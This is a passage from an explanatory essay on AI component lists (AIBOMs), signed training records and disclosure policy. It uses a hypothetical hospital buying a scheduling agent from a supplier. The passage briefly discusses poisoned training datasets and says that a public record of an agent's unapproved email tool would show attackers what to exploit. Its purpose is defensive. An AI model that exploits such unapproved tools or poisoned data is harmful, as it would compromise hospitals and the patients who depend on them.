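The platform doesn't check whether the data are any good. If an attacker had planted harmful conversations in the dataset, the platform would still record and sign a correct hash of the poisoned file. The hospital also has to trust whoever runs the platform and protects its signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

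Other designs rely on special hardware instead of a trusted operator. *Atlas* (2025) records a model's history inside a protected area of an Intel processor. This could let developers run more of their own code, but only on particular machines. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from some protected areas.

A training record also doesn't cover what happens to a model after training. Radanliev and colleagues designed a tool that records a model's state before it loads, while it runs and afterward, and links those records to the model's output. This comes closer to showing what a user is running, but they tested it only in a simulated research environment.

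Maruseac (2025), who also worked on the signing format, wants to combine signatures, training records and AIBOMs so that users can search for every model trained on a poisoned dataset. The search would miss models whose developers hadn't recorded the dataset.

### Secrecy, attackers, cost and false assurance

Suppliers object that component lists give away trade secrets, and training data is often the most sensitive part. They can answer many questions without publishing a list, as Larkspur did about the forum archive. When a supplier won't disclose something, Foley suggests leaving the information with a neutral party, having an outside firm review the system's security, or telling only a few people under stricter confidentiality terms. A competitor posing as a customer could still ask about 500 datasets and work out most of what the model was trained on. Suppliers could limit this risk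 by accepting questions only from real customers who have a specific reason, such as a recall.

A list can also help attackers find known flaws, though this concern is often overstated for ordinary software. Attackers can examine many products themselves, and they need only one flaw, while the hospital has to find them all. The concern is more serious for agents. A public record that WardPlan's email tool needed no approval would show attackers what to exploit, so Fernhill should give permission lists only to the hospital. CISA accepts limits on who can see an SBOM if authorized users can share it with each other and load it into their security tools.

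A supplier's disclosure costs depend heavily on whether its customers ask for the same things. If 200 hospitals each sent Fernhill a different form with 100 questions, it would have to answer 20,000 questions. With a common core list, it could prepare most of the answers once. A common list wouldn't help the hobbyist behind clinic-mix-8b, who has no customers to pay for the work. Friedman and Leiserson think suppliers should be reluctant to use components without basic information about their identity and origin. If Fernhill followed that advice, it would have to research the model itself or choose a better-documented one, which seems fair for a product that hospitals rely on.

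False assurance is the most serious objection, because it could leave the hospital worse off than having no list. SBOM generators have produced valid but empty files, and a signature would make such a file look more trustworthy. Advocates reply that they have never promised complete protection. Friedman and Leiserson say that AIBOMs won't reveal every security problem, and the G7 group says that a list alone isn't enough.

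Those warnings won't help staff who see only "no problems found" on a screen. The hospital's software should show the gaps next to the result, for example "no match in 14 listed datasets; other training data withheld". The display would cover only the gaps that suppliers declare, so high-risk products would still need independent tests.

### When disclosure changes behavior

Governments have long required disclosure in other fields, such as corporate financial reports, nutrition labels and school report cards, with mixed results. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied 18 policies in the United States and elsewhere and found that disclosure policies often fail or even backfire because the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people who receive it. Successful policies provide accurate information, close loopholes as companies find them and,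 above all, focus on what users need.

According to a policy brief from Harvard's Taubman Center, disclosure is likely to work only when it becomes part of the everyday decisions of both those who disclose information and those who use it. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) gives the example of calorie counts on menus, which US law requires in order to involve both restaurants and customers in reducing obesity. Diners have to use the counts when they order, and restaurants have to expect to lose sales if a count is high.

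An AIBOM would fail this test if the hospital filed it away after buying WardPlan, but it could pass if the hospital's scanner checked it every night against new warnings, even if staff rarely opened the file. AIBOMs may have an advantage over menus because a program can do most of the reading. But someone still has to act on a match, and Fernhill has to believe that it could lose a customer by answering poorly.

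That belief may be hard to create. The Transparency Policy Project, which the same researchers run, lists three obstacles: limits on how much information people can take in, companies that game the rules, and a lack of real choice. If WardPlan is the only scheduling program that works with the hospital's patient records, the hospital can't easily switch suppliers. It could still turn off the assistant's email tool, so disclosure is most useful when it covers things the customer can change.

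Disclosure might also improve products even if customers never read it. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success* distinguishes disclosure that helps people choose among existing products from disclosure that pushes sellers to make better ones, and argues that each needs a different test. If having to know its components led Fernhill to remove an abandoned library, every hospital would benefit, even those that never asked a question. So low readership would not prove that AIBOMs had failed, but someone would have to measure whether products had improved.

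Governments rarely test disclosure requirements properly before imposing them. *How Effective are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?* examined major US regulations issued between 2008 and 2013 and found that agencies seldom based disclosure requirements on controlled studies of whether people understood the information better. A simple test of AIBOMs would be cheap. Before settling on a list of fields, a government could give hospital security staff a mock recall and several versions of an AIBOM, then measure how often each version helped them find the affected products and how often it led them to conclude wrongly that an affected product was safe.
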